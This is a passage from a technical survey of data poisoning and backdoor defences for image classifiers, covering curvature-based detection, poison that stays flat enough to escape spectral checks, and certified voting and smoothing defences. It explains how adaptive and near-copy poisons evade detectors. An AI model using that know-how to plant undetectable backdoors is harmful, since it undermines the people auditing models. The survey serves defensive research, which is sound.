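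Other kinds of defence did well against the patch attack. Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method that Lukas and Kerschbaum improved on, cut its success rate to 2%, although it left the overlay attack at 72%. STRIP, which screens incoming inputs, caught 99% of the images with the strongest patches but also flagged 10% of clean images. Weaker patches at test time were harder for STRIP to detect but also made the attack less successful, a trade-off that had almost vanished in the features. STRIP caught 35% of them when the attack succeeded 60% of the time, and 5% when it succeeded 26% of the time.

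*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) treats separation in the features as one of many assumptions that defences depend on. It argues that every defence needs some assumption, because without one a trigger may look like any natural feature of the data.

### Curvature as a warning sign

The adaptive attacks beat particular detectors in experiments. For a mathematical account of how a strong poison could escape detection, it helps to start with a measurement that ought to catch it. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, point out that a trigger is a small change δ to an image that causes a large change in the model's loss L. For small changes,

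$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}(\nabla_x^2L)\,\delta$$

The second term is the slope of the loss in the direction of the trigger, and the third depends on its curvature. The slope or curvature in that direction should be unusually large in a backdoored model but not in a clean one. The input Hessian, ∇²L, contains the curvature in every direction, and its top eigenvector is the direction with the most curvature. That direction is a list of pixel changes, so a defender can display it as a picture and look for a trigger.

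Earlier work had mostly looked for poison in the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's weights. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Granziol and Flynn found that poison barely changed this curvature but greatly increased the curvature with respect to the input. Their calculation also suggests that a fainter trigger should be easier to detect from the input curvature, which favours the defender. If curvature accounts for the whole change in loss, a trigger half as bright needs four times the curvature to have the same effect.

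### When the poison is strong and the curvature small

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this warning sign can fail. The proof uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for an input x by comparing it with all n training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are, K holds the similarities between training examples, and y holds their labels. A larger λ makes the method fit individual examples less closely. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel regression, so mathematicians often study kernel regression instead.

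Suppose an attacker adds m nearly identical examples at a point ζ, all with the label 1. They share the work of fitting that label, and each gets a weight of 1/(c + k_ζ m), where c = nλ and k_ζ is the similarity of a poisoned example to itself. If the clean examples have little influence at a triggered input x₀, the poison changes the prediction there by

$$\Delta f=k_0\,\frac{m}{c+k_\zeta m}$$

where k₀ is the similarity between x₀ and the poison. With both similarities equal to 1 and c = 100, one poisoned example changes the prediction by 0.01, a hundred change it by 0.5, and 900 by 0.9. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off.

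The theorem measures curvature by the squared slope of the prediction at x₀, which equals

$$\Lambda=R\,(\Delta f)^2,\qquad R=\frac{\lVert\nabla_x k(x_0,\zeta)\rVert^2}{k_0^2}$$

Doubling the effect therefore quadruples the curvature, so strong poisons would be conspicuous if R never became small. With a linear kernel, R never becomes small. Similarity is then the dot product of x and ζ, which has the same slope everywhere, so moving the trigger closer to the poison doesn't hide it.

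The result is different for what Granziol calls the exponential kernel, usually known as the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),\qquad R=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}$$

Here r is the distance between the triggered input and the poison, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. As r approaches zero, R vanishes but the effect stays large. With ℓ = 1 and m = c = 100, the formulas give:

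| Distance r | Effect Δf | Curvature Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |

At distance 0.1, the poison is stronger than at distance 1 and about 37 times less visible. A triggered input that nearly coincides with the poison is near the top of the peak that the poison creates in the prediction, where the prediction is highest and the slope is almost zero.

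How much this helps the attacker depends on the ordinary curvature of a clean model. If that curvature is 0.01, the poison at distance 1 stands out once its effect passes 0.1, which takes about 20 copies. At distance 0.1, the effect would have to reach 1, which it never quite does no matter how many copies the attacker adds. The summary of *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* for general readers calls this a "twilight zone".

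Real triggered photographs are not near copies of one another, since one may show a truck and another a frog. Granziol answers that they become near copies in the network's features. In a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poison, the average features of the nine other classes lay between 5.1 and 6.2 units from those of the target class. With the trigger added, these distances fell to between 1.1 and 1.8. The triggered images therefore moved towards the target class, but this doesn't show that they are close relative to a length scale, because an ordinary network doesn't have one. Small distances in the features also don't guarantee a small slope in the pixels, because the slope depends on how sharply the features respond to each pixel.

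### Where else a defender could look

The theorem concerns the slope at the triggered input. That slope matters to a defender who screens incoming inputs, since he may be screening a triggered image without knowing it. A defender who audits the model can measure the slope anywhere, including at points where it is still steep. The slope peaks exactly one length scale from the poison, where Λ is 0.092 in the example, and moving the trigger closer to the poison doesn't change this.

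If the defender had the training data, he could start at each example and step one length scale away in any direction, because the hill is round. This would reveal the poison, but also any group of a hundred nearly identical genuine pictures, and he would still have to decide which group was planted. If he had only the model, he wouldn't know where to start. The curvature falls to 0.0003 three length scales away, so he would need a directed search, much as in trigger reconstruction.

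The proof also leaves out part of the curvature. For the squared loss used in the theorem, the full input Hessian is

$$\nabla_x^2L=\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f$$

and Λ comes from the first term alone. At the top of a hill the slope is zero, but the surface still bends downwards. In the example at distance 0.1, assume that the prediction was zero before the poisoning and measure the loss against the attacker's label of 1. Then f − y is about −0.5, the prediction bends by about −0.5 in every direction, and the second term comes to about 0.25. That is a hundred times larger than the 0.0025 in the table. It shrinks as more copies bring the prediction closer to 1, but with 900 copies it is still about 0.09.

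This extra curvature is nearly the same in all directions, so it wouldn't reveal what the trigger looks like, but a defender might still use it to detect that something is wrong. Granziol describes near-copy poison as "provably spectrally undetectable", and the appendix states the result for the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian, but the proof covers only the squared slope. This guarantee is much weaker than the cryptographic standard of Goldwasser and colleagues, which rules out every test that runs in feasible time.

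The poison in the theorem is also a tight cluster, which is what spectral signatures are used to find. If the clean examples with the same label lie elsewhere in feature space, the cluster should be easy to find. The adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues evade detection partly by scattering the poison, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The two ways of hiding therefore conflict, and neither paper shows a poison that combines them.

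### The lag on CIFAR

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Granziol trained 110-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L-shaped trigger and poison rates from 0.1% to 3%. Granziol measured visibility by how closely the top eigenvector of the input Hessian matched the trigger. As the poison rate rose, the backdoor began to work before the match became noticeable. At higher rates, the L often appeared in the eigenvector.

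The lag is good evidence that this check misses some working backdoors. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiments averaged the Hessian over a dataset, while the theorem describes the curvature at one triggered input. Averaging could hide a small poison for reasons unrelated to flatness at that input.

The main experiments also gave the attacker more power than a data poisoner has, because the software chose again which images to poison each time it loaded them. At a poison rate of 1%, about 60% of the images outside the target class would carry the trigger at least once during 90 passes through the data. Granziol repeated the test with a fixed set of poisoned images, as in true data poisoning, and again found a lag, though the attack was slightly less successful.

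In these runs, the trigger's match with the top eigenvector sometimes fell again at higher poison rates while the attack kept working. The trigger had moved to the second or third eigenvector, so a defender who displayed only the first could miss it. A defender also has to recognise the trigger in a noisy picture, whereas the experimenters already knew the trigger and compared each eigenvector with it.

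An attack that warps the image slightly gave a different result. People find the warping hard to see, but the top eigenvector showed a grid pattern even at a poison rate of 0.1%. This result agrees with the earlier calculation that subtle triggers need more curvature, although Granziol presents it only as an anecdotal observation.

### A penalty on sensitivity

Granziol also proposes a defence that doesn't require finding the poison. During training, the defender adds a penalty for steep slopes in the input:

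$$\mathcal J=\mathbb E[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert^2$$

A larger κ makes the model less sensitive to small changes in an image, including triggers. In kernel regression, the penalty also makes the model fit its training data less closely. Granziol calls the resulting trade-off between safety and accuracy unavoidable. But the theorem is about fit to the training data, and a looser fit doesn't always lower accuracy on new images. In the experiments, though, a stronger penalty always reduced test accuracy.

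The table below gives results at a 2% poison rate for networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. The cropping and flipping made the penalty work much better.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

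The strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor after 90 passes, but accuracy was about six points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovered four of those points but also restored most of the backdoor. At about 79% accuracy, the attack succeeded roughly 71% of the time with either length of training, so the extra passes didn't help the defender there, though they helped a little at other accuracy levels. These runs drew new poisoned images on every pass, so longer training also gave the attacker more of them, which may make the defence look worse than it would against a fixed dataset.

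Granziol's explanation of why the penalty works is less convincing. For the exponential kernel, the penalty acts like a longer length scale, which Granziol says makes it harder for a trigger to count as a near copy of the poison. But the paper defines a near copy as one whose distance is small compared with the length scale, so a longer length scale should make it easier. In the example, doubling ℓ from 1 to 2 raises the effect of a poison at distance 1 from 0.30 to 0.44 and lowers its curvature from 0.092 to 0.012. The benefit may come from nearby clean examples, which the simplified model ignores and which have more influence when the length scale is longer.

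### Poison that shows in the curvature but not in the accuracy

An attack can also escape ordinary testing while having a large effect on the model's input curvature. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) altered training images so that the finished model would have normal accuracy but react badly to small disturbances. The attacker needs access to the whole training set, but doesn't control the training or know the victim's model. The attacker changes each pixel by at most 3 parts in 255 to increase the input curvature around every image.

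Poisoning left one network's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at 72%, but shrank the smallest change that could fool it to about a third of its former size. On CIFAR-10, another network's accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, a drop that many developers would notice. With random noise added to the test images, the clean version of that network still reached 80%, while the poisoned version reached only 45%. The attacker also had to alter many of the training images, about 40% in a longer version of *Deferred Poisoning* (2024), before the damage became clear.

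A defender who checks only accuracy could miss this attack, but one who measures input curvature is measuring what the attacker increased. Smoothing the loss with respect to the model's weights, a common way to make training more stable, barely helped. When He and colleagues penalised the input curvature directly, the CIFAR-10 network they tested became harder to fool than a clean one, but its accuracy fell from 76% to 71%.

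## The view that learners should tolerate poison instead of looking for it

The first two views are about whether a defender can find the poison, either in the data or in the model. Other researchers would rather change how developers train models, so that no small set of examples can change a model's answer. If fifty examples can't change the answer, an attacker who poisons fifty gains nothing, even if no one can detect them.

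Tolerance could also help a defender who does search for poison, because the attacker then has to use more of it. More poison made backdoors easier to find in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, and it weakened the concealment that Qi and colleagues designed. But a few poisoned examples can look just like a few unusual but genuine ones, so a learner that ignores the poison has to ignore those genuine examples too.

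### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed what they believe was the first defence with a certificate against general poisoning, in which the attacker can insert or remove any examples up to a limit. The defender computes a number from each training example (for images, the sum of the pixel values) and assigns the example to one of k parts according to the remainder when that number is divided by k. The defender then trains a separate model on each part and takes the most common answer, as in the voting design from NIST's list, so one inserted or removed example can change only one vote.

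This requires each example's part to depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to parts in rotation, adding one at the top of the list would move all the others to different parts, and every model could change. Training on an unchanged part must also produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

If n_c models vote for the winning class c, the number of insertions and removals that cannot change the answer is

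$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

This is half the winner's lead, rounded down, because each changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The term 𝟙[c′<c] equals 1 when the rival class would win a tie. If 250 models vote 160 to 60, with the other 30 votes scattered, 49 poisoned examples can at worst make the vote 111 to 109. A fiftieth could produce a tie, which the attacker wins only if the tie-break favours the rival class.

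Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. The same vote therefore tolerates only 24 altered examples.

The defender calculates all this from the training set he has, which may already contain poison. The guarantee covers every dataset within 49 changes of his. If the attacker inserted no more than 49 examples, the original clean dataset is one of these, so the answer is the same as clean data would have given, even though the defender never learns whether there was an attack.

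The certificate also applies to backdoors, because the defender can compute it for an input that carries a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data. If it does, the vote reproduces the clean model's mistake.

### What the vote costs

Each of the 250 models trains on only 1/250 of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The last column of the table below gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

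| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

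The method does well on digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. It does badly on CIFAR-10, where Lukas and Kerschbaum's ordinary models reached about 95% accuracy. Even with 50 models, voting lowers accuracy by roughly 25 points, and it tolerates nine changes to the training data for half of the test images. That would cover the five-image backdoor in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests but not the fifty-image one.

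Adding models can reduce the number of changes a vote tolerates, even though it raises the upper limit, which is k/2 for k models. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers the number tolerated from nine to five, because the 250 models, trained on 200 images each, disagree so much that the typical lead shrinks. A vote of 160 to 60 would be unusually decisive there, since 64% of the models would have to agree and a single model is right only 35% of the time.

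Much less accuracy is lost if the defender trusts the images and worries only about their labels. Levine and Feizi's second method lets every model learn from all the images without labels, and divides only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, the vote on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images it tolerated 392 changed training labels. The method offers no protection against clean-label poison.

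*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a stronger guarantee from the same data by assigning each example to several models in a fixed pattern. Bagging, another variant, trains each model on a random sample of the data, and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

Data scraped from the web can require a very large number of models. An attacker who controlled 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M could replace them, which counts as 80,000 changes. Even with a unanimous vote, tolerating that many changes would require 160,000 models, each trained on about 2,500 images.

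### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue that there is little room for a cleverer method that tolerates as much poison while giving up less. For a particular input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples that even the best learner needs to classify it fairly reliably. They conjecture that, given N training examples, no learner can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Beyond that, an attacker who knows what clean data looks like and can both insert and remove examples could reduce the learner to guessing.

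If an input takes n = 200 clean examples to learn and the training set has N = 50,000, the limit is on the order of N/n = 250 poisoned examples. The conjecture doesn't fix the constant, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower. The reasoning is that when N/n of the training examples are bad, a random sample of n contains one bad example on average, and the learner needs n good ones to learn the task.

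Partition voting comes close to this limit. A defender who splits the data into N/n parts gives each model the n examples it needs, so most models are right and the vote tolerates a number of changes equal to some fixed fraction of N/n. If the conjecture is true, the only way to improve on partition voting by more than a constant factor is to find learners that need fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tried this by training the individual models on more heavily varied copies of their images (shifted, recoloured and so on). The models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. The vote tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. When they used a nearest-neighbour rule for the individual models, partition voting also did about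 as well as a similar nearest-neighbour defence that had seemed to beat it when the user accepted low accuracy.

### How far the proofs go

Wang and colleagues give proofs for several simplified tasks. In one, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. With m equally common inputs, the learner needs about m clean examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input, and an attacker needs to poison only about 1/m of the data, namely the copies of that input. In another task, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups with k labels. It needs about k examples, and the attacker needs to poison about 1/k of the data.

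They also give a more general argument. Imagine two possible sources of data, U and V, for which the correct answer on some input differs, and let δ be the total variation distance between them. Their theorems show that

$$n\ge\frac{\tau}{\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\big[\text{changes needed}\big]=\delta N$$

The first gives how many clean examples a learner needs to tell U from V with confidence τ. The second gives how many of N examples an attacker must change, on average, to make data from U look exactly like data from V. If n is close to 1/δ, the attacker needs about N/n changes, as conjectured.

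But the theorem shows only that n is *at least* about 1/δ, and n can be far larger when labels are noisy. Suppose 51% of the copies of some input have the correct label and 49% have the wrong one. A learner that takes the majority label needs about 4,000 clean copies to be right nine times out of ten. With a million copies, N/n is about 250, but the attacker has to flip about 10,000 labels to turn the majority of 510,000 to 490,000 into a tie. This discrepancy grows as the split gets closer to even, so no constant factor bounds it.

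The proof for data in overlapping bell-shaped clusters has the same gap, since it also gives only a lower limit on n. The conjecture therefore looks sound when examples are informative and labels are reliable, but too pessimistic when the learner has to average over a lot of noise. In the noisy case, splitting the data also gives less protection than a single majority vote over all of it.

### Random subsets and random noise

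Partition voting assumes that a poisoned example can contain anything. But many attackers make only small changes to each image so that it still looks normal, and a defender who assumes this can get stronger guarantees. The usual technique is randomized smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise many times and takes the majority answer. Researchers first applied it to test inputs and later to the training set.

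*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines several kinds of noise. The defender draws a random sample of k training examples, adds noise to their features, replaces some of their labels at random, and trains a model. The defender then adds noise to the test input and records the model's answer, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and returns the most common answer.

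Their certificates let the defender set four separate limits on the attacker:

- how many training examples he can poison
- how far he can change the features of each
- how far he can change its label
- how far he can change the test input, for example by adding a trigger

Earlier certificates covered only some of these. One method used random samples without noise and assumed that one poisoned example in the sample, however slightly changed, was enough for the attack to succeed. Another, called RAB, added noise to the entire training set without sampling.

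The proof rests on how similar the noisy training sets made from clean data are to those made from poisoned data. An f-divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

$$D_f(P\Vert Q)=\mathbb E_Q\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)\right]$$

The ratio dP/dQ measures how much more likely an outcome is under P than under Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Total variation distance is one such divergence. If this distance is at most τ, poisoning can lower the winner's share of the vote by at most τ and raise the runner-up's by at most τ, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 2τ.

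Suppose that m of N training examples are poisoned, each moved by a distance of at most ε, and that the defender adds Gaussian noise of size σ. A random sample of k examples contains s poisoned ones, where s follows a binomial distribution. Rose and Oprea's method then gives

$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s]\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt s}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. There are N^k possible samples, far too many to check one by one, but the bound depends only on how many poisoned examples each contains, which leaves k + 1 terms to add up.

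For 60,000 training images, 60 of them poisoned, with samples of 100 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Largest change to each image (ε) | Largest shift in the vote (τ) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 6.6 points |
| 2 | 9.1 points |
| no limit | 9.5 points |

With pixels running from 0 to 1, the single bright pixel in *BadNets* is a change of about 1. Noise helps a good deal against very faint poison but hardly at all once each image can change by 2, when sampling provides nearly all the protection. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in experiments on MNIST. At ε = 1 the defence could certify against substantially more poison than sampling alone, but by ε = 2 this advantage had nearly disappeared. In practice they use other divergences, which give tighter limits than total variation.

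The new method improved on RAB most clearly against backdoors. On the easy task of telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, RAB could certify nothing useful once more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. The new method still classified and certified over 45% of test images correctly when 2% was poisoned. Its random samples usually contain very few poisoned examples, whereas RAB keeps all of them and has to add enough noise to mask their combined effect.

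Noise also makes the individual models worse. Without poison, plain sampling always had higher accuracy than sampling with feature noise. Random labels were especially harmful, and improved on plain sampling only in tasks with two classes. In one such task, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, heavy noise on both features and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set. Rose and Oprea say the best balance between sampling and noise is still poorly understood.

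The guarantees also hold under narrower conditions than those of partition voting. They assume that the attacker can replace examples but not add or remove them. The defender also estimates each vote from a finite number of models, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in these tests). The tests used 10,000 trained models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, which is feasible for small classifiers but seems impractical for a large language model.

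### Differential privacy

Developers sometimes limit the influence of each training example for a different reason, to protect the people whose data they use. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

When ϵ and δ are small, nobody can tell from the model whether a particular person's record was in the data, and a single poisoned record can barely change the model.

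The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples rises. With δ = 0, m poisoned examples can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most e^{mϵ}. If ϵ is 0.1 and the attacker's target would have been misclassified 1% of the time without poisoning, ten poisoned examples can raise this to at most 2.7%. With fifty, the factor is 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

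Rose and Oprea describe work that improves on this basic calculation. Researchers first certified a private model's overall accuracy, then its individual predictions, and in 2026 extended the approach to backdoors. The mathematics is closely related to that of smoothing, because one family of f-divergences also describes how private a training method is.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

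The methods described so far require the defender to control the training, so someone who buys a finished model can't use them. If the seller planted a cryptographically undetectable backdoor, the buyer can't find it either. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the buyer can sometimes remove it anyway.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute 17 + 30, the user picks a random number, such as 58, and asks for 17 + 58 and 30 − 58. The correct answers are 75 and 72 (−28 plus 100). The user then asks for 75 + 72 and gets 47. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. By repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority result, the user is almost certain to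 get the right total without finding out where the program is faulty.

An attacker would not choose errors at random, though, and could beat this version by corrupting every sum that comes to 47, which is only 1% of all sums. In the constructions for machine learning, the defender therefore has to choose queries more carefully. To classify an input x, the defender queries the model at other points, each of which looks like an ordinary random input, and combines the answers to determine the answer at x. A backdoored model that is accurate on average must be right on most ordinary inputs, so the attacker cannot have corrupted the answers to many of the queries.

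Ordinary smoothing of test inputs doesn't give this protection, because it queries the model at points close to x. An attacker who has chosen x in advance can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering average accuracy.

The defence works only if the correct answers follow a pattern that lets the defender infer one from others. For labels close to a linear function or a polynomial, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give methods that clean the answer to one input at a time. For yes-or-no labels close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features, they can produce an entire clean model. The result is essentially what the defender would have got from a clean original, so it can still be wrong for reasons other than the backdoor.

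The paper also shows that no such method can work for every kind of data, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The assumption here concerns only the true labels, which the attacker cannot control. But nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph is anything like a low-degree polynomial in its pixels. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

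### The cost to rare data

Every method that limits the influence of training examples limits genuine examples as well as poisoned ones. Suppose a hospital has twelve scans of a rare disease, and its classifier is certified to give a new patient the same diagnosis after any twelve insertions or removals. Removing the twelve scans is one such change, so the classifier must give the same diagnosis without them and cannot have learned the disease from them. When a fact appears in only m examples, the developer can have a model that relies on those examples to answer a question or one whose answer is certified against m changes, but not both.

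In a vote among 250 models, at most twelve would be trained on any of the scans. Those models could change the result only if the other 238 were almost evenly split.

The memorisation task that Wang and colleagues analysed is the extreme case. If the answer for an input appears in a handful of examples and nothing else in the data bears on it, an attacker only needs to change those examples. No training method can prevent this, so rare inputs are the easiest to poison. This is why the conjecture applies to each input separately. Wang and colleagues note that models learn to recognise a handwritten 1 more easily than a 6, 8 or 9, and expect the harder digits to be more vulnerable.

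The traffic-sign results show how quickly accuracy can fall when each model has few images per class. There are 43 classes, with about 900 images per class on average. With 50 models, each trains on about 18 images per class, and the vote is 89% accurate. With 100 models, each trains on about nine, and accuracy drops to 56%. For smaller-than-average classes, each model would have even fewer images.

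A developer could soften this by certifying only common inputs and letting the model rely on rare examples elsewhere. Partition voting already does something similar, since predictions that win by a wide margin get large certificates and close votes get small ones or none. But splitting the data still leaves each model with less data to train on, and an attacker targeting a small group of people would aim at the inputs without certificates.

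### Beyond the certified limit

A certificate doesn't cover attacks that exceed its limit, but the vote probably survives more poison than the certificate guarantees. To change the result of the 160 to 60 vote with 50 or 51 poisoned examples, an attacker would have to put each one in a different part, choose only parts whose models had voted for the winner, and make every one of those models switch to the runner-up. He can work out which part an example will land in if he knows the rule for assigning them, but switching a model with a single example is much harder.

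Certified accuracy is also pessimistic about attacks on many inputs at once. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use his whole budget on each test image separately. A real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned examples for all the images, and the best set for one image may do nothing for another.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to calculate exactly how much poisoning it takes to change an answer, even in a very simple setting. The attacker can only flip labels, wants to change the answer for a single input, and knows that the victim will use some linear classifier with two classes. The paper defines a dataset's robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the attacker's answer for that input.

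Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in reasonable time on every large dataset. The proof starts from a well-known hard problem about networks, which is to choose as few points as possible so that every link touches at least one of them. Gupta and colleagues turn this into a poisoning problem by building a dataset in which choosing a point corresponds to flipping its label.

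Useful estimates are still possible despite this result. Their program splits the dataset into small parts, finds the exact number of label flips an attack needs on each, and adds them up. The total can't exceed the number needed for the whole dataset, because any attack on the whole dataset also has to succeed on every part. For an upper estimate, it is enough to find one linear classifier that gives the answer the attacker wants and count the labels it contradicts.

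In a dataset with thousands of handwritten digits, changing the labels of two images was enough for some linear classifier to read a particular 0 as a 4. Across 15 public datasets, the average robustness was as low as 3% of the labels. These figures are for ordinary data without any defence. An attack also counts as successful if a suitable classifier exists, even if the victim's training would have produced a different one. Still, poisoning beyond the estimated limits significantly changed the predictions of trained classifiers.

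### When robustness to altered inputs makes backdoors worse

Many developers already use a different kind of robust training, called adversarial training, to stop attackers from fooling a finished model with small changes to its inputs. During training, the developer looks for changes that fool the model and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. A backdoor's trigger is also a change to an input, so adversarial training might help against backdoors too.

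Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found instead that making a network more robust to altered inputs made it more vulnerable to backdoors. Strengthening a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input had the same effect on CIFAR-10, raising the network's accuracy on altered inputs from 0% to 13% and the backdoor's success rate from 45% to 99%.

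That seems to contradict Granziol, who found that the same kind of penalty weakened a backdoor.

The kind of poison may explain the difference. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of Weng and colleagues' paper suggests a narrower reading of their results, in which robust networks are more likely to pick up triggers on images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class because they rely on different features from ordinary networks. An ordinary network can classify such images from fine details and pay little attention to the trigger. Robust training discourages a network from using details that a small change could erase, so a bold and consistent trigger becomes more useful.

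Granziol put the trigger on images from other classes and gave them the wrong label. The trigger is then the best explanation for the label in either kind of network, so a penalty that makes the network less sensitive to it can only weaken the backdoor. This account fits both sets of results, but nobody has confirmed it by testing both kinds of poison under the same penalty. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers called its analysis of the causes too preliminary. Until someone runs that test, a developer who trains a model to resist altered inputs shouldn't assume that it also resists poisoned data. The training may have made clean-label backdoors easier to plant.

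## Can detection be guaranteed without knowing the attack?

Esfandiari and colleagues offer a proof that a defender can detect any effective poisoning of a dataset without guessing how the attack works. This seems to contradict *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, which holds that every defence needs some assumption about the attack or the data.

The two claims are compatible because Esfandiari and colleagues give the defender a clean dataset for comparison, while the defender in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* has only the suspect dataset.

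### Comparing suspect data with clean data

In Esfandiari and colleagues' definition of a trigger attack, the attacker chooses some training examples and alters their inputs and labels. The attacker can use any rule to choose and alter them, including a random one, and can have unlimited computing power. The definition excludes attacks that add new examples and attacks whose poisoned labels differ from the answer the attacker eventually wants.

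The clean dataset must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of its examples is equally probable. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition, but photographs from a website whose content changes over the years don't, because the early ones differ systematically from the late ones.

The Conformal Separability Test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with a model trained on the suspect data. For a single test input, it works as follows:

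1. For each possible label, measure how badly the input with that label fits each model.
2. Convert each measurement into a p-value, which is roughly the share of examples that fit at least as badly. A label with a p-value of 0.02 fits worse than about 98% of examples.
3. For each label, keep the smaller of its two p-values.
4. Take the largest of the numbers kept. If it is no higher than a threshold ε, no label is plausible under both models, and the test flags the input.

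Suppose the input is a picture of a frog with a trigger that makes the poisoned model predict "airplane". The clean model might give "frog" a p-value of 0.60 and "airplane" 0.02, and the poisoned model might give them 0.03 and 0.70. The smaller p-value is 0.03 for "frog" and 0.02 for "airplane". The larger of these two is below ε = 0.1, so the test flags the picture. Without the trigger, "frog" would have a high p-value under both models, so the test would not flag the picture.

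The labels whose p-values exceed ε form a prediction set, Γ. For exchangeable data, a standard result guarantees that this set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. With two independent clean datasets, both sets contain the correct label, and therefore overlap, with probability at least (1 − ε)². The theorem says that if D is clean and P is an effectively poisoned version of it, the sets overlap less often than that:

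$$\Pr\big[\Gamma_D^{\epsilon}(x)\cap\Gamma_P^{\epsilon}(x)\neq\emptyset\big]<(1-\epsilon)^2$$

Much of this follows from the definition of "effective". An attack is effective on an input if the clean model's prediction set excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set contains only that label, so the two sets can't overlap. An attack that ranks the attacker's label just above the true one but leaves both in the set doesn't count. When ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.81, so the attack has to be effective on more than 19% of the inputs.

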